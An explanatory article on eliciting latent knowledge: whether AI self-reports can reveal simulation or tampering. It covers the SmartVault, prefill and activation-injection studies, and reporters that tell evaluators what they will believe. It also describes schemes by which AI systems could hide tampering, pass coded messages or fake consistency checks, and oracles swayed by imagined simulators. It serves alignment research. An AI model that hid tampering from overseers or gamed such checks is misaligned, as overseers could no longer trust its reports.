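# Whether a model's self-reports can reveal that it is being simulated or that its inputs were tampered with

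## What is being asked of the model, and how an answer can be scored

An AI model can represent facts about its situation that the people using it can't see. For example, it may have detected signs that a camera feed is fake, that someone rewrote its earlier words, or that its environment is a test. Researchers call the task of getting such facts out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge*. The most direct method is to ask the model, but it is hard to tell how much to trust its answer.

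### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and motorised devices. The devices can stop even a sophisticated burglar if they are operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the devices, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that has learned to take the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predict what the camera will show if the AI carries those actions out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks a sequence of actions that this second model scores highly.

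Some sequences that score well are bad for the owner. One might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and another might make the camera show an untouched diamond whatever happens in the room. This can happen without any malice in the setup, because the search selects for good footage, and faking the footage may be easier than stopping the thief.

The predictor, though, has to predict the faked footage correctly, and it could hardly do that without modelling the fake, so there is reason to think it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues offer three informal signs of knowledge, as they have no formal definition: the question is about something definite in the outside world, some feature of the model's computation tracks the answer, and that feature improves the model's predictions. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model represents and uses in this way but that the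 people questioning it cannot observe directly.

To access this information, they consider adding a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's computation about what is happening and learns to answer questions about it. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and, if the answer is "no", reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. An owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the security system itself is also already in a dangerous position.

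Something is "latent" if the questioner cannot see it, whether or not the model can see it directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human. The human and the drone's AI receive the same data, but the human cannot interpret the laser points, so the AI may have a much better idea of the shapes and distances around the drone.

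In the SmartVault, the reporter is added to a system that otherwise only predicts video. In today's chat models, the same network usually both forms a picture of its situation and writes the answer. A *self-report* is a statement by such a model about its own situation, beliefs or internal state, whether volunteered or given in reply to a question.

### What "simulated" and "tampered with" can mean

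The question "Is this a simulation?" has several readings, and the right answer on one reading can be wrong on another.

The question is most often about a *simulated environment*, meaning surroundings that testers have built to look real to a model, such as a made-up company with its own email and files. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises a test, whether or not it mentions this. This version of the question is the easiest to study because the testers know the true answer. Models can also mistake something real for a simulation, as in the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models called the real internet a simulation.

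A hypothetical scene is different because a question about it concerns what is true within the scene. The SmartVault's predictor receives many action sequences that the AI will never carry out, and the futures it predicts for them are imaginary in that sense. The diamond may still be genuine within the imagined scene, so answering that nothing there is real would be true but wouldn't help the owner.

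The broadest version of the question is whether the model's whole world is simulated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the possibility that a predictor comes to believe that a simulation generated all its training data, or that simulated cameras are producing what it sees. Unlikely observations could make it suspect this more strongly. For example, someone running a simulation might arrange a lucky result from a true random number generator. Further evidence would not easily settle the question, because the same evidence could appear inside the simulation.

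*Tampering* covers any change that makes what a model or its overseers see differ from what happened. Christiano and colleagues mention several ways this can happen with sensors, including data that never came from the camera, failed light detectors, and a working camera that points at a moving picture. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) separates "real positives", where the measurements look good because things are good, from "fake positives", where they look good because of tampering. The paper suggests, in what it calls a quite speculative view, that telling these apart may be notably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because the two cases differ in structure and failed attempts at tampering can leave evidence.

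A model's inputs can also be tampered with through text. A language model rereads its own earlier output as it writes, and whoever runs the software can edit that output. A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tamper in three places: the opening of an answer, a complete earlier reply, and the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. For instance, a model that consistently prefers indie games might be given a prefill that argues for blockbusters.

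Besides changing the text, researchers can alter a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing its input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and injected the difference, which represented "all caps", into the model. Sometimes the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It noticed the injection before its output had been affected in a way that could have revealed the concept.

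In the SmartVault, the AI's own plan causes the tampering, so the owner is asking the AI to report on itself, whereas with prefills and injected concepts, someone else has interfered with the model. So good results in one setting are only weak evidence about the other.

### Three conditions for a useful answer

An answer is useful if the model represents the fact in question, can use that representation when it answers, and reports the fact without distortion.

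The model may not represent the fact it is asked about. Christiano and colleagues allow that a human operator might occasionally devise a trick that fools both the predictor and the people watching, in which case even a perfectly honest reporter would give the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means accurately reporting one's beliefs, from truth. In one of their examples, a wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", and a capable weather-reporting model stops relying on it after learning of the fault. If the model had never learned of the fault, "no wind" could have been an honest answer on a stormy day.

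A model's activations can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, during the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether one had taken place. By default, its most likely answer was "no" whether or not there had been an injection. The researchers also translated the activations of the inner layers into the words those layers favoured. After an injection, these shifted clearly towards "yes" around layer 60 of 64, but the last two or three layers sharply weakened the shift.

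A more common tool for looking inside a model is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a fact from the model's activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews probing and related work and concludes that relevant knowledge is "often present before it is reliably expressed in model outputs." A probe can therefore help distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but does not report it. However, a successful probe does not prove that the model could have used the fact in an answer.

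Finally, the subject of a question and the model's training can both distort the answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour. On harmful behaviours, the rates that models gave for themselves were 0.15 lower, on average, than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. The questions were about future conduct, so the figure does not apply to questions about tampering, but it shows that asking a model about itself can shift its answer in a flattering direction. Training can also distort answers if it produces a reporter that outputs what a human viewer would believe instead of what the predictor has inferred.

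A mistaken "no" looks the same in all these cases. A "yes" is also hard to interpret, because the model may be guessing or may tend to answer "yes" whatever its situation.

### Hits, false alarms and likelihood ratios

Experimenters can score a model's answers only across a set of cases in which they already know the truth. The *hit rate* is the share of tampered cases in which the model reports tampering, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean cases in which it does so. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 100%.

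The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio* of a "yes", which is how many times more often a "yes" occurs with tampering than without. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the steps for applying it, which are to convert the starting probability into odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back into a probability.

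Suppose tampering occurs in 5% of cases, and a model has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6. The starting odds of tampering are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and multiplying by 6 gives about 0.316. Converting these odds to a probability gives 0.316/1.316, so a "yes" raises the probability of tampering from 5% to about 24%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 cases, the 50 that involve tampering produce 30 correct alarms and the 950 clean ones produce 95 false alarms, so only 30 of the 125 alarms are correct. Of the 875 "no" answers, 20 are wrong, so a "no" lowers the probability of tampering from 5% to about 2%.

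Parikh and colleagues class a ratio between 5 and 10 as moderate and one above 10 as large and often conclusive. But in their example, an eye scan with a ratio of 20 raises a patient's probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to only about 34%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which experiments often set far higher than it would be in practice. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its response. With that starting probability, a ratio of 6 would make a "yes" correct about 86% of the time.

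Real models can do much better or much worse than the invented one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen their question both with no introduction and after a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states. Their rates are the average probabilities that Qwen gave to the word "yes". The last column of the table again assumes that tampering occurs in 5% of cases.

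| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| Qwen, question alone | 0.3% | 0.2% | about 1.5 | 7% |
| Qwen, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | about 50 | 72% |

Both Qwen rows used the same model and the same kind of injection. Only the prompt differed, so a poor score may reflect how the question was asked.

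Claude Opus 4.5 did well by this measure in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It detected between 9% and 35% of prefills that went against its preferences and raised no false alarms. The measured likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, but a finite sample cannot show that the true false-alarm rate is exactly zero. For example, no false alarms in 300 clean cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would put the ratio between 9 and 35. A "yes" from this model is strong evidence of a prefill, but a "no" is weak evidence against one because the model misses most of them.

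Some researchers combine the two rates into one number, *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean cases that the model correctly passes. This number can hide how reliable a model's alarms are. The invented model with 60% hits and 10% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 75%, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached at most 68% in these tests, even though Claude's alarms are far more reliable.

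Probes usually give a score instead of a yes or no, so their users must choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. *AUROC* measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random tampered case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three tampered cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the tampered case scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. When tampering is rare, an overseer needs a detector that catches many tampered cases at a low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC does not guarantee this.

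Parikh and colleagues multiply the ratios from an eye-pressure reading, an examination of the optic disc and a scan. This works only if the tests err independently. Repeated answers from one model are unlikely to meet this condition, because whatever makes one answer wrong can make the others wrong too.

Asking the question can also change what it is meant to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) points to a long record of this effect in research on people, where researchers address it by adding a comparison condition that differs only in whether the measurement is taken. A question that mentions tampering may make a model suspicious of ordinary text, so experimenters need to ask the same question in clean cases. They also need some runs without the question to learn whether the suspicion was there beforehand.

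A good score also doesn't show where the answer came from. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. The same models' predictions about capable AI agents in general did at least as well, at 0.28. The equivalent check for tampering is to give the same transcript to a different model. If the second model spots the edit just as often, the first model's answer may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model has special access to its own state.

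All these rates come from cases in which the experimenters knew the truth, usually because they had done the tampering. Parikh and colleagues note that a diagnostic test catches fewer cases of early disease than of severe disease, so its published hit rate may not apply to a particular patient. Similarly, rates measured on known tampering may not apply to the cases that matter most, which are the ones people cannot recognise and the hardest to include in a test.

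## Why training on correct answers may not produce truthful reports of tampering

Tampering that people can't recognise is a problem for training as well as for testing, because people who can't tell that a camera feed is fake can't mark a model's answer about it as right or wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with an obvious plan, which is to train the reporter on scenes in which people are sure what happened and hope that it also answers honestly when they aren't sure. A weak AI could operate the SmartVault during this training, so that any tampering would be crude enough for the labellers to notice.

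Training on correct answers could produce truthful reports. The predictor must already represent what is happening in a scene to predict the footage, and the easiest way to answer a question may be to put that representation into words. But a different kind of reporter would do equally well in training and never mention tampering that people can't see.

### Two reporters with the same training score

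The argument uses a simplified predictor that uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions to their known values, then calculates how likely the possible values of all the other variables are, including the later footage. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of these probabilities must reflect the tampering.

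The person who labels the training scenes also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. This person sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infers what probably happened, and answers the question from the relevant variables.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human thinks in terms of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the human description that fits. If the diamond is in the bag, the translator reports that it is there, even when the footage shows the robber leaving empty-handed.

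A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. (The name has nothing to do with simulated environments.) The predictor's other inferences about the scene don't affect the answer.

Some invented numbers show how the two compare. They assume that the predictor itself recognises every case of tampering.

| Scenes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
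|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training scenes, all labelled correctly | Matches 1,000 labels | Matches 1,000 labels |
| The same scenes, but a trick fooled the labeller in 10 | Matches 990 labels | Matches 1,000 labels |
| 1,000 new scenes, 10 with tampering that people can't see | Reports all 10 | Reports none |

When every label is right, both reporters score 100%, so the score does not favour either. When 10 labels are wrong, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10 scenes even though its answers are correct, so training favours the human simulator. On the new scenes, the human simulator is still 99% accurate, but it misses all the hidden tampering. It catches every obvious case, so a test that used only tampering people can recognise would give both reporters the same hit and false-alarm rates.

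The wrong labels favour the human simulator only because they follow a pattern. If the labeller had instead pressed the wrong button in 10 random scenes, the human simulator, which predicts the labeller's beliefs, would disagree with those 10 labels just as the truthful reporter would, and both would score 990.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing labelling errors. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and could train another AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. They could also search for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, and check or discard them. If training needed only 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, it could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues are more worried that the two reporters would score equally well on perfect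 data, because cleaner labels would not change that.

Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks don't reason with a tidy Bayes net. But they want a training method that works however the predictor thinks, and some predictors might reason this way at least some of the time. Their research resembles a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The breaker's counterexample only has to be possible, so it is not evidence that the failure is likely.

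### Labels from the person who did the tampering

One way to get correct labels for harder scenes is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what happened. Experimenters do something similar when they plant tampering themselves.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. A direct translator describes the scene correctly, but a reporter that simulates this observer does not.

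However, a better human simulator could also answer correctly by simulating an observer who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. It would match every label the operator supplied, except perhaps in scenes where the operator had also fooled the predictor, and the direct translator would get those wrong too. The human simulator would still miss an attack that relied on something no person knows, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets an AI corrupt the camera's memory.

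Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants help people learn more about the world before they label anything. This again lets people label more cases correctly, but training a network on data may take fewer resources than teaching people some of the same things. In that case, the predictor could still know things its labellers don't, however good their assistants were. So when researchers plant tampering and train a model to report it, success doesn't show whether the model is a direct translator or a simulator of a very careful experimenter.

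### Three proposed repairs

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original paper, offered prizes for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The Center found a possible counterexample to every family of proposals the results describe.

The owner could install extra sensors that the AI is not asked to predict, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. This might expose tampering that the main camera misses. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a human simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then reports what a person would infer from the full set. The simulator might detect the hidden sensors or infer their locations from the owner's past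 behaviour. If it is uncertain whether a sensor exists, it can still predict what that sensor would show and include the reading.

Some tampering might also go undetected by every sensor. In an extreme example, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with replicas. If someone breaks a replica egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

The owner could instead check for tampering afterwards by asking how few steps it would take to make the sensors show something suspicious. The hope is that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that then takes *N* steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps are enough to expose it. By the same formula, 3,100 steps of tampering would take 300 steps to undo, which is more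 than a fresh 200-step attempt, so the most thorough tampering would look the least suspicious.

If two scenes produce identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the footage stays the same.

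The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the footage, and answers as if that story were true. Its answers vary as the trainers wanted, but they don't depend on what happened to the diamond.

Many entrants tried to fix this by rewarding only useful variation. For example, a second AI might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. But the two AIs could then develop a code in which the reporter's wording carries information unrelated to its meaning. Trainers could standardise the wording, but the reporter could still put the code into answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center notes that the footage does not settle whether tampering occurred, so the reporter could use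 that answer for the code too.

Another proposal in the competition was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the diamond, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator reports a theft every time, but a human simulator reports nine thefts and then says the diamond is safe. To penalise that change, we need a way to tell that the ninth and tenth scenes are similar, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, a tiny change to its state, such as adding "not", can describe a very different world, so an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly.

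**Using the reporter to change the predictor's beliefs.** Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that tests whether a reporter's answers are consistent after an artificial change to the predictor's beliefs. The trainer takes a scene in which the diamond is safe and asks what would follow if it were missing. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "no" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" and reruns the parts of the prediction that depend on what changed. The trainer then asks more questions about the altered scene and checks whether the answers are plausible. This method is appealing because the trainer knows what is supposed to have changed, even when the scene is too complicated to judge from the footage.

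The change is easiest to make if each answer depends on a few fixed variables in the predictor. The Alignment Research Center doubts this is true in general, because a predictor might store the same kind of fact in different places for different scenes.

A reporter could also fake the exercise. In the counterexample, it monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state and acts as an ordinary human simulator as long as that part looks normal. If that part looks altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "imagine that the diamond is missing", and answers as a person imagining this would. Writing a short message takes a smaller change than consistently removing a diamond from the predictor's picture of the world. The algorithm searches for the smallest change, so it will select the message, and the reporter's answers will be fully consistent with each other.

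Several of these failures occur only if a human simulator, even with added tricks, is simpler or faster than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide whether each cell in a grid lives or dies. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator only needs the rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator could be simpler. Nobody knows whether translation is this complex in a present-day language model, and for an idea as familiar as "someone edited this text" it may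 not be.

### Whether the predictor has to know about the tampering

The arguments so far assume that the predictor represents the tampering and that the difficulty is getting that information into the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questions this assumption, using an analogy with prime numbers.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. It raises a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, but most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. For instance, 15 fails when *a* is 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

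A few numbers that are not prime, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors. The test gives the same result in both cases, and its calculation doesn't show which reason applies.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a prediction that the camera will show smiling people. Primes correspond to futures with happy people, and Carmichael numbers to futures in which someone has tampered with the camera. Carmichael numbers are rare, so someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever find one. But if an AI searches for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, it may well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for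 actions that lead to good footage could find tampering, even though the predictor's calculation never separates tampering from success. The Alignment Research Center concludes that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" about the tampering and would be unable to answer honestly.

Better tests for primes exist, such as the Rabin-Miller test, which also examines smaller powers. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560, so 561 can't be prime. However, mathematicians used the Fermat test for many years before they found a reliable fast alternative, and there is no obvious way to strengthen the weaker test automatically. A training process might likewise find a predictor that works well without finding a way to separate its two reasons for predicting good footage.

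If no efficient method could tell the two mechanisms apart, rewarding honest answers would not help, because training could not find a reporter capable of giving them. Examining the predictor's internals would fail for the same reason. The post's author knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms cannot be told apart efficiently, but he gave only about a 20% chance that both such mechanisms can always be distinguished and this is enough to rule out sensor tampering.

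This doubt is weaker when the predictor needs to model the tampering to predict the footage correctly, as in the basic SmartVault story, and stronger when the observations would be the same with or without tampering. If a thief uses the real diamond to generate perfect false footage, the predictor may not need to work out whether the diamond is still in the vault. Similarly, a chat model might deal competently with a made-up company's email without computing whether the company exists. If asked about this later, it would then be guessing on the spot.

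The post also considers what to do if the two mechanisms can't be told apart. Owners could protect their sensors so well that tampering becomes harder than the real task. They could also try to make accidental tampering practically impossible, and then look for signs that the planner, the part of the AI that proposes actions, is trying to tamper. A planner that deliberately pursues one kind of success might have to distinguish it from the other, even if the predictor can't.

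### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues ask what feedback on answers can guarantee, without considering how a predictor works inside. They describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, which is a Bayes net that also includes decisions, made by an agent, and utilities, which are the rewards used in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

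Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The diagram has arrows from these measurements and the question to the AI's answer. It also has a variable for sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The AI can still make a good guess about sunshine, because sunny days tend to be warmer and drier. The developers can't reward it for being right about sunshine, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

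An answer is *honest*, in their definition, if the agent considers no other answer more likely. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every alternative *y′*,

where *o* is everything the agent observes and the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. This means that an honest answer is a best guess and does not include the agent's level of confidence. A model that considered tampering 40% likely would be honest if it answered "no" to "Has someone tampered with this?" An overseer would usually want to know about the 40%, so it would be better to ask for a probability, and Friedl and colleagues note that their definition would need to change for questions of that kind.

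Correct feedback can reward honesty. If an agent earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, its expected reward for an answer is the probability it gives to that answer. An agent that thinks sunshine is 70% likely expects 0.7 for "sunny" and 0.3 for "not sunny", so it does best by giving its honest opinion. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and whose decisions are checked after the match by a flawless video review. The referee should always follow the linesmen, because no other policy does better on average. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false.

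An agent's honest answers are always true if its observations determine the correct answer and it is capable enough to draw the right conclusion from them. A perfect forgery violates the first condition, because the agent would observe the same thing whether or not the scene was genuine.

In practice, the reward comes from an evaluator who may not see the truth, so the agent does best by giving the answer the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always does this an *evaluation simulator*. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could be a machine.

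The effect of an evaluator's mistakes in training depends on whether the agent can learn to predict them. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a random 1% of scenes. The truth is still the best guess about what the evaluator will accept in any given scene, so honesty still earns the most reward on average. But if one particular trick always fools the evaluator, the false answer earns the most reward in scenes with that trick. Friedl and colleagues prove that if such predictable mistakes occur in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest.

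This is a stronger version of the example with 10 wrong labels, in which the direct translator scored 990 out of 1,000. But it applies only to agents with optimal scores. Real training normally stops short of the optimum, so it could still produce an honest model despite a few wrong labels.

**When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training.** The main theorem covers this more favourable case. It has four premises:

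- The reward in training depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is right in every training situation.
- The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

If all four hold, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

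The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator will believe. Both goals call for the same answers throughout training because the evaluator is always correct during training. A capable agent that always pursues the second goal therefore gets a perfect training score, so an indifferent training method could produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent works out what the evaluator will believe and says that, even though its own model of the world implies the right answer.

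The proof depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the training method might return any agent with a perfect score. Given that premise, it is not surprising that the method might return a bad agent. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a solution would have to change. Developers could try to make the evaluator reliable in every situation the agent will ever face, or they could find a training method that they know favours honest agents over others with the same score. Better instruments help with the first approach by giving evaluators access to facts that were once hidden from them, but the theorem still applies if even one blind spot remains.

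Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, so "tampering" means the same thing to both. They further assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. This can hold even when a sensor is broken, because the agent still correctly reads the false measurement. It is less clear how the assumption would apply when researchers alter a model's activations, since this can interfere with how the model processes what it reads. Finally, for their results on learnable mistakes and on when honest answers are true, they assume that the agent's answer does not affect its reward by changing the world. This assumption fits a weather reporter better than an AI whose answers decide which plan its owner carries out.

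### How likely an honest reporter is

The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter, but it doesn't give the probability. Training could produce one 99% of the time or almost never without contradicting the proof. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* notes that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This would help if honest translation is simpler than predicting the evaluator, and hurt if it is more complicated. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes.

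The paper also tests an idea several entrants proposed for the 2022 prizes. Trainers would collect judgments from evaluators of increasing quality, tell the model which evaluator produced each one, and then ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is only somewhat better than any in training and still misses some tampering. The model might also behave unpredictably when given a quality rating that no real evaluator could have.

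In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. A label in the prompt indicated how easily an imagined evaluator could be swayed. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for approving one, with the amount depending on how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers used a new label, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

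The model trained with these labels approved 21.6% of incorrect answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The improvement depended on the labels matching the rewards, because the rate was 47.6% when the researchers shuffled the labels. But the model learned to follow the label in only six of the nine runs. In the other three, it kept approving wrong answers much as the original model had.

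This is some evidence that a model can extend a pattern to a better evaluator than any it has seen, and that whether it does so can depend on the random seed. It is weak evidence about hidden tampering. Whenever the reward for approving a wrong answer was below 1, training already rewarded the model more for rejecting it, so the model had seen many cases in which the truthful answer earned the higher reward. The difficult cases of tampering are also ones that no available evaluator can check, unlike one-digit sums, which anyone can check.

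Developers can also use more than the model's answers. The theorem covers training methods that can't distinguish agents that behave the same in training, and a method that examines the reporter's internal workings might be able to. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties of this kind, including one on computing time. A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the footage. The penalty may not be enough if the training questions are easy, because a person's reasoning about them could be quick to imitate and a large predictor slow to translate. Christiano and colleagues regard this as one of the more hopeful approaches, since well-chosen harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

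Another option is to penalize reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished footage. This penalty fails if a robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then infer the owner's belief that the diamond is safe before it can infer whether that belief is true, so the dishonest answer is available sooner.

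In 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center later moved away from training a reporter to answer questions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. This approach looks for a difference in what causes the predictor to expect good footage, so the model would not have to describe the tampering in words. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes its main aim as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect misaligned behaviour.

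## Predictors that suspect their whole world is a simulation

Even a perfectly honest reporter could give bad answers if the predictor had reached a strange conclusion, such as that its data come from a simulation whose operators want to influence its predictions. Researchers call this *anthropic capture*. The name comes from "anthropic" reasoning, which is reasoning about where an observer like oneself is likely to be, and not from the company Anthropic. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase for an AI with modest goals that thinks it may be in a simulation and behaves in the way it expects the simulators to reward. With predictors, the worry is that the simulators may be hostile to the people asking the questions.

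### An honest oracle that gives bad advice

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an AI oracle that always tries to predict what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with aliens and asks the oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in. On any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would approve.

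But the oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Decisions this important are rare, and a short simulation of only the oracle and its observations would take little compute. If someone ran millions of these for every real decision, the oracle would almost certainly be in one of them. It concludes that the simulators probably want to influence oracles that reason this way, and that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show it a disapproving President after a war and an approving one after a surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender is more likely to win approval.

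In this scenario, the simulators only need the real oracle to expect that they exist. The oracle never lies, and the simulators never touch the real world.

### The malign universal prior

Matolcsi's story simplifies an argument that Paul Christiano published in 2016 about the *universal prior*. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a predictor gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of a string of bits *x*:

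M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the predictor divides M for the string with a 1 added by M for the string so far. No computer can calculate M exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of a predictor that considers every explanation.

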